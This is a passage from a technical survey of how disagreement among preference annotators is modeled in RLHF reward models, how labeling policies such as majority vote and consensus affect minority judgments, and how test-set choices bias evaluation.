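where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies for one rater and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first part, so collecting endless labels from the same few people leaves an error that never goes away. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person. But one comparison is very weak evidence about that person's weights, so a dataset meant for personalization needs a compromise.

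A developer can also represent different tastes using only vote counts, without knowing who cast each vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models so that the weighted share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who preferred it. On the necklace pair, the models that favor the long answer should carry 60% of the weight. The method adds one model at a time, training each to correct the existing models' errors in the vote shares. On real datasets, the shares matched approximately.

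### Predicting a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues also worked without names. Their reward model predicts a normal distribution for each response, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a high $\sigma$ means that people would judge the response very differently. Training on a pair has four steps:

1. The model predicts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for both responses.
2. The difference between their rewards then has mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$. The correlation $\rho$ is the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, because people tend to give similar responses similar rewards.
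3. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. This gives a predicted probability for each kind of vote.
4. The loss is the KL divergence between these probabilities and the annotators' actual votes, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.

Suppose $\mu_A - \mu_B = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$. If both standard deviations are 0.25, the model predicts that nearly all votes will split about evenly between ties and slight preferences for A. If both are 1, it predicts that 24% of people will significantly prefer A and 8% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would have to treat the two cases alike if it scored the responses the same way in both.

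A model trained for HelpSteer2 predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It flags a dispute when ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely.

They measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pair with significant preferences on both sides gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary models, the disagreement score was how close the two rewards were.

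| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Rating regression, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Rating regression, every label | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
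| Mean and variance, KL training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The older method learns only which response won and ignores ties and the strength of preferences. The new training made the model much more accurate, so this extra information seems to matter.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.16 over standard reward models, from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The comparison is a little generous, because a score with an AUROC below 0.5 ranks worse than chance, and a developer could reverse it. Reversing the scores of the model trained on every MultiPref label would give an AUROC of 0.562, reducing the gain to about 0.05. On HelpSteer2 the gain would still be 0.13.

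An AUROC of 0.615 is also low for practical use. Suppose annotators have significant preferences on both sides for 11% of pairs and agree on the rest, and the predicted disagreement scores in each group follow a bell curve. If a developer flags the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, only about one in five of the flagged pairs will be disputed.

A normal distribution also has just one peak, so it can't represent two opposed groups of annotators. For the joking answer that people rate either 1 or 5, it would make 3 the most likely rating. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this with a model that refines random noise step by step into a reward, so repeated draws can form several clusters. They compared the draws with repeated human ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The draws formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that had both low and high ratings,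 but also for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other.

### What anchors add

Pairwise votes can't fully determine a mean and a variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses the formula

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $r$ is a response's mean reward, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to both means changes nothing, as in the Bradley-Terry model. But multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes nothing either. A 60% vote fits a small difference in quality with mild disagreement as well as it fits a large difference with severe disagreement.

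The proposed solution is to add two anchor labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. In effect, every response gets a label of bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

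With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that 84% of people place above the low threshold and 16% above the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

The training loss adds an anchor term to the soft-label loss on pairs. The anchors came from a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek-V4 judges. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models with 1 billion parameters.

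| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

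Skywork anchors gave the highest or tied-highest accuracy on every dataset. The gains on MultiPref were also large for 3-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy rose from 73.2% to 82.1% with Skywork anchors. On PPE-P, a test of human preferences, the 1-billion-parameter models gained much less. The best anchored model led the best unanchored one by 1.2 points on one dataset and by 0.3 points or less on the others.

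These gains may not have come from better estimates of disagreement. In the theory, anchors reflect how different people would judge a response, but in the experiments one model gave each response a single verdict, so the anchors contained no information about how people differ. They still contained a lot of information about quality, since the Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. A fairer test would give an ordinary Bradley-Terry model the same anchor labels.

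The data also leaves out some of the disputes that matter most, because the researchers discarded pairs with an exactly even vote, including every 2–2 split in MultiPref. PersonalLLM's ten "annotators" are reward models, not people.

### Penalizing disagreement

The most common proposal for using a model's predictions of disagreement is to lower the reward of divisive responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tried this on data that combined judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A model that predicts a distribution of rewards did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked responses by their average reward, but only 13.4% when it ranked them pessimistically.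 With pessimistic ranking, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several penalties are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation runs over the predicted rewards, and $\beta$ is the drift penalty, as in DPO. A very large $\beta$ gives the average reward, and a very small one gives the lowest. For fairly large $\beta$, the result is roughly the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

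Suppose 60% of people would rate a response 5 and 40% would rate it 1, for an average of 3.4. The formula gives 3.2 if $\beta$ is 10, 1.9 if it is 1 and 1.1 if it is 0.1. With $\beta$ at 1 or 0.1, a bland response that everyone rates 3 would win, although most people prefer the first. That outcome seems right if the 40% object to something dangerous, but not if they dislike a joke.

Much of this work instead addresses the uncertainty that the reward model may be wrong. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preferences and measured how much their scores varied. It then trained language models with a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, that penalizes this variance. These models' responses had less variable rewards than those of models trained with ordinary PPO. But if the data clearly shows that people are split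 over a response, ten reward models can still give it the same score.

The anchor experiments tested penalties by having a reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses. Choosing by a low quantile of the predicted rewards led to higher scores from a larger reward model, which acted as the judge. The diffusion model gained much less from a similar penalty, at most 0.38 percentage points of accuracy. Its predictions were more useful for deciding when not to trust a choice. Setting aside the least certain 30% of cases in one benchmark raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

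### Asking, applying a policy or personalizing

The model could ask what the user meant when annotators disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, and the developer could apply one rule to disagreements about refusal, such as refusing if any annotator thinks the model should. Zhang and colleagues used their model of HelpSteer2 ratings to look for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. They propose handling divisive cases differently during training, but they didn't train a language model to ask questions or follow a rule when predicted disagreement is high.

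Personalization serves differences in taste better than a common rule does. Some of what looks like taste, though, is just a different use of the rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by predicting that person $j$ will rate a response $a_j r + b_j$, where $r$ is the shared reward. The method then pulls each person's $a_j$ and $b_j$ toward the population's values, giving the personal estimate a weight of

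$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much people really differ and $V$ is the sampling variance of the personal estimate. If $\tau^2$ and $V$ are both 100, someone who seems to rate 20 points above average gets a correction of 10 points. With four times as many ratings, $V$ falls to 25 and the correction rises to 16.

For 1,394 people in PRISM, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points with one correction for everyone, 23.7 with a separate correction for each person and 23.3 with Raj's method. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because the correction doesn't change the order of responses as long as $a_j$ is positive. The correction therefore can't capture someone's preference for short answers, as Barreto and colleagues' weights can. It may still help when a language model trains on the rewards. In a test with PPO, training on the uncorrected reward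 collapsed once the model had drifted far enough from its starting point, but training on the corrected reward did not.

A personal reward model can be accurate but still hard to train on. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that simulated robots learned to satisfy some users' reward models much more easily than others'. Training on the easier ones first and reusing the results raised average satisfaction to between 1.2 and 2.1 times that of the strongest alternative. The "users" were scripted preferences about things like speed, so it isn't known whether language models have the same problem.

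### What it costs

Estimating disagreement directly takes several judgments per pair, which multiplies the cost of labeling. The extra votes can help even without a new kind of reward model. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among MultiPref's four annotators to measure how strongly people prefer the winning response, and accuracy on RewardBench was 3 points higher than with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Response times, which would be much cheaper to collect, worked poorly as a substitute.

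A model of individuals needs many judgments per person instead. MultiPref's annotators judged about 180 pairs each on average, but most chatbot users will never rate that many. PRISM's participants each had only five or six conversations. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) selected users with at least five preference pairs on topics where tastes could plausibly differ, and kept only pairs that divided a set of model judges. This left 723 of PRISM's 1,500 participants and 131 users from Arena. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests adaptation to new users with 50 pairs each in one of its two datasets, which is meant to represent limited feedback but is still a lot to ask of a new user.

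The curator also has to store who made each judgment. Barreto and colleagues need only an arbitrary ID, not a name, but a stable ID still links everything a person chose. In a dataset about controversial topics, those choices could reveal someone's politics or religion, and details such as age and country could make the person identifiable. Leaving out the demographic details may do little harm. Raj tested six and found that only gender was reliably linked to how people use the scale, explaining 1.8% of the variation in their baseline ratings. Methods that use only vote counts avoid this privacy risk, but they can't personalize.

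The hardest problem to control is that a model can learn annotators' carelessness along with their preferences. People with identical preferences will often disagree if their choices are inconsistent. If the inconsistency is spread evenly across the dataset, the model will mostly overestimate disagreement everywhere. It is worse if people skim long technical answers, because the model will then predict that those answers are divisive, and a penalty on disagreement will push the language model away from them. Raj's method doesn't solve this, since it assumes the same amount of noise for everyone and so gives as much weight to a careless rater as to a careful one with similar data.

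Ghafouri and colleagues found no distinct group of careless annotators in PluriHarms that a developer could remove first. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, and inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person. Inconsistency can also come from non-attitudes (having no settled opinion), as well as carelessness. Instead of removing annotators, a developer can use repeat judgments to estimate how much of the predicted disagreement is only inconsistency.

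## What each policy does to minority judgments

A developer that doesn't model individual annotators trains on whatever its labeling policy leaves in the dataset, and some policies leave very little of a minority's view. Suppose a group makes up 20% of annotators and judges certain items, such as jokes about its religion, opposite to everyone else. Five randomly chosen annotators judge each item. The chance that exactly $k$ of them belong to the group is

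$$P(k) = \binom{5}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{5-k}$$

A majority vote records the minority group's view only when at least three of the five annotators belong to that group, which happens on 5.8% of the items. A full-consensus rule keeps an item only when all five annotators come from the same group. This leaves 33% of the items, and 99.9% of those are labeled with the majority's view.

| Policy | Items kept | Labels that record the group's view |
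|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 100% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 10.4% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 5.8% |
| Majority of eleven | 100% | 1.2% |
| Full consensus of five | 33% | 0.1% |
| Soft label from five | 100% | 20% on average |
| Annotator-level labels | 100% | 20% of rows |

A developer that uses majority vote and pays for more annotators per item to improve quality will record the minority group's view less often, unless it also changes how it combines the votes.

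The soft label's 20% is an average across items. On about a third of the items, none of the five annotators belongs to the group, so neither a soft label nor annotator-level labels record the group's view. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) likewise notes that having few annotators per item makes it less likely that someone with the relevant background will see a given item.

Smaller groups are more likely to have no rater on a given item. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) lists Black raters as 12.6% of the pool in DICES-990, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and 9.0% in PRISM. If a curator drew five raters per item at random, 51% of items would have no Black rater using the DICES-990 pool, and 62% using the PRISM pool. Which group is in the minority also depends on recruitment. White raters make up 68.5%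 of the PRISM pool but only 22.7% of the DICES-990 pool.

The table leaves out adjudication and flipping because their results depend on who or what decides. An expert who shares the majority's view would not record the minority group's view on any of the items. A language model may be closer to some groups than to others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content-moderation judgments with those of ten demographic groups. When profiled on three of the datasets, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth dataset, the pattern varied from model to model. A curator who flips labels to match a model that is furthest from young sub-Saharan African men will probably overrule them more often than other annotators.

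### Which groups majority labels miss

Members of real groups rarely all agree, so measured differences are much smaller than in the example. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label in a dataset of 14,071 texts, labeled by 1,481 annotators as positive or not. Average agreement with the majority label, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

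Annotators' agreement with the majority varied far more within each group than between the groups. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.27, more than five times the gap between the group averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more often than a randomly chosen Black annotator in only about 55% of pairs.

Majority labels had very low agreement with about a third of all annotators, more than 450 people, though some of them may have been careless. How much minority judgment is lost also depends on the question. In a dataset of emotion labels, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on "disgust", while the majority labels for "joy" matched most annotators about equally well.

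For safety judgments, the most detailed evidence comes from DICES-350, in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. Oesterling and colleagues took the majority label within each demographic group and fitted a short set of rules to predict it, such as "the model changes the subject after a false claim". They compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority. Most groups had distinct rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. These rules explained least for women, White raters, Gen Z and people with a college degree. Those were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority already reflected their views.

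In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The method's rules can count only toward "unsafe", so the comparison can detect when a group thinks the majority is too lenient but not when it thinks the majority is too strict. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding underrepresented groups' unique rules to the majority's. Those groups could then mark a conversation as unsafe but never as safe, so a model trained on the result would probably refuse more.

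Demographic groups don't always judge differently. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions, for about 23,000 judgments in all. Every demographic group chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. Groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios, but this result suggests that curators should check for a demographic split before assuming one.

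Readers often can't check whose judgments a policy overruled or removed. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half of them, 78 in total, don't report annotator demographics. At least 48 settled disputes by simple majority, and nine discarded the disputed items.

### From labels to behavior

Keeping a group's judgments in the data doesn't ensure that they affect what a trained model does. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a reward model that represents this perfectly gives that response a slightly higher reward. A language model trained only to maximize reward will then give that response every time, even though 49% of people prefer the other.

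The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this, but only a little. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share $p$ of people prefers response $y$ to the alternative, the best policy under RLHF or DPO satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model favors neither response, a 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98–2 at $\beta = 0.01$.

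By the same formula, the labeling policy may matter little at this stage. Suppose a reward model learns the average support for the 20% group's view from many similar items. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds against the group's preferred response are about $10^6$ to 1 with soft labels, $10^{12}$ to 1 with majority labels, and $10^{30}$ to 1 with full consensus. Real training stops before it reaches these extremes, but a user is unlikely to see the group's preferred response in any of the three cases.

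A minority group's votes matter more when the other annotators are divided. Suppose the group makes up 20% of annotators and all its members prefer B. If 40% of the other annotators also prefer B, then B wins with 52% of the votes, but it would lose with 40% if the group were removed. Removing annotators can therefore reverse a model's behavior on close questions. In PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed some majority harm verdicts.

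The result also depends on the starting model. If people split evenly between two responses, the formula leaves the starting model's odds unchanged, however lopsided they are. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's relative probabilities for two of its own responses were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and tends to shrink as the response gets longer. Length alone could make a starting model strongly favor the short answer to the necklace question.

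Both papers propose training methods that keep the proportions. Slocum and colleagues split the drift penalty into two parts, with a weight $\alpha$ on variety and a weight $\beta$ on staying close to the starting model. The best policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, people's preferences are no longer raised to a high power, but Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values between the standard setting and 1, because response quality fell as $\alpha$ rose. Xiao and colleagues' method reduced a measure of the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for a smaller model.

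Methods like these reproduce the proportions in the reward model, so the labeling policy greatly affects a minority view's share. A reward model trained on majority labels would give the 20% group's view a share of 5.8%, and one trained on full consensus would give it 0.1%.

Matching proportions has a cost, though. If a model always gives the majority's response, 80% of people get the one they prefer. If it gives each response in proportion to its support, members of the majority get theirs 80% of the time and members of the group 20% of the time, so the overall figure falls to

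$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

The minority group does better than before, but most of its members' requests still get the response they don't prefer. To serve both groups well, a model needs to have information about each user's preference or ask for it.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared averaging everyone's preferences with learning each group's preferences separately, in a controlled setting without labeling errors. Learning them separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Averaging can therefore harm minorities even when every label is sincere and correct.

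### Five treatments of the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the treatment of disagreement among raters affects trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering.

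The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. They used DPO, with less toxic responses as the chosen ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models and the approximate number of labels each treatment leaves.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
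|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote and six times as much as full consensus. But the policies also left very different amounts of data. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the responses, so full consensus leaves about a twentieth as many labels as keeping everything. The study reports equal amounts of data for its comparisons between demographic groups and between training algorithms, but not for this one. Dataset size could explain some of the effect, and perhaps most of full consensus's poor result.

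The three middle rows start from the same number of labels, so comparing them is fairer. Averaging did clearly better than majority vote. Keeping all ratings did only slightly better than averaging, despite three times as many labels. These results are good evidence against discarding dissenting ratings, but weaker evidence for storing them separately, because averaging also merges them into one number.

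Majority vote was also at a disadvantage here because each response had about three ratings on a five-point scale, and the researchers broke ties at random. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, three raters would all disagree 48% of the time. The "majority" label would then be one rater's opinion, which may explain why majority vote did hardly better than choosing one rater. Five annotators choosing between two responses can't tie, so the 53% figure may not carry over to preference pairs.

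Lower toxicity also doesn't guarantee better representation. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. A model that becomes much less toxic may match women's judgments better and men's worse, which the toxicity score would not measure. Researchers could test this directly by asking people from each group to judge the trained models' responses.

Training on one group's ratings at a time had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. GPT-4o-mini supplied these scores as well. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85%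 of the time on 50 responses, but that doesn't show which group's idea of emotional awareness the scores reflect. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses than White participants did, and conservative participants saw more than liberal participants did. A scorer that applied White or liberal participants' standards would give higher scores to models trained on their ratings.

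### When several responses are acceptable

A preference pair records which response someone prefers, but not whether the other one was also acceptable to them. This matters for minorities because being outvoted harms them much less if they also find the winning response acceptable.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to prompts on topics from local online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and could mark any number of them as acceptable. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority approval, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one response that a majority had approved.

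The responses that lose this way can be reasonable. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two of them also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against the person's career, but a single-winner rule would have dropped it. In another of the paper's examples, a question about Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A model that learns only the first answer leaves out the history of Malaysians in Sabah and Sarawak.

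The overall acceptance rate is enough to explain the 79% figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment were an independent draw at that rate, a response would win majority approval 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The 79% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that different cultural perspectives lie behind the responses.

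The study also shows how a single-winner rule can exaggerate differences between responses. The first response won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, but a majority approved of them on nearly the same number of prompts (79, 80 and 73, respectively). The top responses tied on 44 prompts, so the first response's lead may partly reflect how the researchers broke ties.

The sample is too small to describe Malaysia. The final analysis included 20 of the 53 people who registered, and some age groups had only one member. Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random, so people from the peninsula may have judged questions that mainly concern Sabah. They also didn't train a reward model. Their method is still easy to reuse. A curator who asks annotators which response is better and whether each is acceptable can distinguish a 4–1 vote in which the dissenter accepts both responses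 from one in which the dissenter finds the winner offensive.

### The case against preserving every dissent

Some dissenting judgments are mistakes. In DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues found raters who called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they had been told to judge the chatbot's response. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced the data, acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings may not express a preference at all.

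If all dissent is error, the opening figures measure each policy's accuracy rather than how much minority judgment it erases. If everyone prefers A and each annotator errs 20% of the time, majority vote is right on 94.2% of items, and full consensus is right on 99.9% of the items it keeps. Discussing their own method, Slocum and colleagues similarly concede that favoring the majority can usefully remove noise. They note that people disagreed 37% of the time in Anthropic-HH, partly through random error.

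Annotator IDs can help distinguish random slips from a group's shared view. If dissent comes from random slips, someone who dissents on one item has only a 20% chance of dissenting on the next. If it comes from a group with its own view, the same people will dissent on every item of that kind. A curator can run this check without knowing the annotators' backgrounds, but it can't identify someone who always misreads the instructions in the same way.

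Another objection is that a sincere judgment can endorse harm. If 20% of annotators see nothing wrong with helping someone track a former partner, a model still shouldn't help one time in five. A developer can reasonably overrule such judgments under a written policy, as researchers did with Arena votes against refusals. But sometimes only the minority recognizes the harm, for example when a slur is familiar mainly to the people it targets. The share of annotators who disagree doesn't distinguish these cases. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) suggests predicting individual annotators' opinions to find items on which a particular community should give more judgments or make the decision. That seems better than treating all dissent alike, since it directs effort to items where annotators' backgrounds are likely to matter.

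Demographic labels are a poor way to decide whose dissent to keep. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added information about annotators' groups to a model that predicted each person's toxicity labels, and found no significant improvement. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individuals' ratings on five datasets. The models couldn't do this from demographics alone, but did much better with examples of how the same person had rated other texts. Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every group they compared, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

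Suppose we change the opening example slightly, so that 70% of the group and 30% of everyone else prefer B. B then has 38% support, and 63% of its supporters are outside the group. A curator who protects only the group's votes will miss most of B's supporters, and will also protect the votes of the 30% of the group who prefer A.

These findings concern individuals, so they don't rule out differences between group averages, which can still make a model worse for one group overall. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing annotator-level labels and, where developers can do so responsibly, demographic information. A curator can use the labels to train models and the demographic information to check how well the results serve each group.

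A product also can't both comply with a request and refuse it, and users may find it hard to rely on a model that answers the same question differently at random. This argument is weaker for disputes where the model can accommodate both sides. It can mention both 1957 and 1963, ask whether a user wants a short answer, or remember that someone prefers one. But a rule about dangerous requests can't make an exception for the group that objects to it, because people could get around the rule by saying that they belong to that group.

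For rules like this, a soft label does very little for the dissenting group, since the trained model will follow the majority anyway. The group would gain more from having a say in the rule before annotators start applying it.

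## How test sets affect the choice of policy

To find out which policy works best, a curator trains models under each one and compares them on a test set. Whoever built the test set also had to relabel, drop or keep its disputed items, and that choice can determine which policy scores best.

In the earlier example, a group makes up 20% of annotators and judges certain items opposite to everyone else. A reward model that always predicts the majority's judgment will match 80% of individual judgments on those items. It will match 94.2% of the labels if the test set uses the majority vote of five annotators, and 99.9% if the test set keeps only items on which all five agree. A developer who uses either test set will see little or no loss of accuracy from erasing the group's view.

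### Two reward models and a 3–2 vote

Suppose two reward models score the necklace pair, on which three annotators preferred the long answer and two preferred the short one. Model 1 gives the long answer a 95% chance of winning, and model 2 gives it 60%. Cross-entropy is the soft-label loss from earlier, where $p$ is the target probability for the long answer and a lower loss is better.

| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
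|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the majority label | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Cross-entropy against the majority label ($p=1$) | 0.05 | 0.51 | Model 1 |
| Cross-entropy against the vote share ($p=0.6$) | 1.23 | 0.67 | Model 2 |

The two models have the same accuracy. Their cross-entropy differs, but the overconfident model scores better unless the target is the vote share. If the curator had dropped the pair from the test set, none of these scores would include it.

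The choice of test labels can also reverse how two models rank. Suppose five annotators agree on 60 of 100 pairs and split 3–2 on the other 40. A model that always predicts the majority label matches 100% of majority labels and 84% of individual votes. A model that correctly predicts each annotator's vote matches 100% of individual votes, but only 84% of its predictions match the majority labels.

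In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy also failed to show a real difference between models. On MultiPref, their mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as an ordinary one, and only a separate test of how well the models detected disputes gave a reason to choose between them. Two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters had similar accuracy, at 65.1% and 63.8%, but detected disputes no better than chance.

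### When models clean the data and score the result

An evaluation is circular when the models that clean the data and the model that scores the result tend to rate the same answers highly. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to a certain kind of question, but both the cleaning models and the scoring model rate long ones higher. The cleaning models remove pairs in which annotators chose the short answer, so the trained model writes longer answers. Its score rises even though most people like its answers less.

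To limit this problem in PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li used three scorers from outside the committee and had people compare 50 pairs of answers from models trained on Anthropic-HH with and without majority removal. They report high agreement between these people and GPT-4o but don't give the kappa.

GPT-4o was both the cleaner and the judge, with the same prompt for both jobs. Shared preferences between cleaner and judge can inflate scores, but they didn't guarantee good ones here. After removal of the pairs it flagged, GPT-4o rated answers from models trained on the remaining pairs as better than or equal to the baseline's on only 49% of prompts for Anthropic-HH and 47% for HelpSteer2, compared with 67.5% for UltraFeedback and 73% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

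Reward models can also favor answers from the model they were built on or from its family. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a slight bias of this kind when reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. All three PrefCleanBench scorers are built on Llama 3 or 3.1, and the main experiment trained Llama3-8B. This bias should mostly cancel out, because the models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data started from the same base. A shared preference for length wouldn't cancel out, because cleaning can change answer length.

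The committee's reliability is also uncertain. Yeh and Li chose its members by their scores on RewardBench, but Liu and colleagues found that as models' scores on that benchmark rose from about 80 to above 90, their scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently rise.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure recall (the share of bad pairs a method finds) or the false positive rate (the share of good pairs it flags), because nobody knows which labels are correct. A method could therefore remove many good labels and still raise the reward. They suggest building a benchmark with some verified labels, which would help with factual errors but not with differences in taste.

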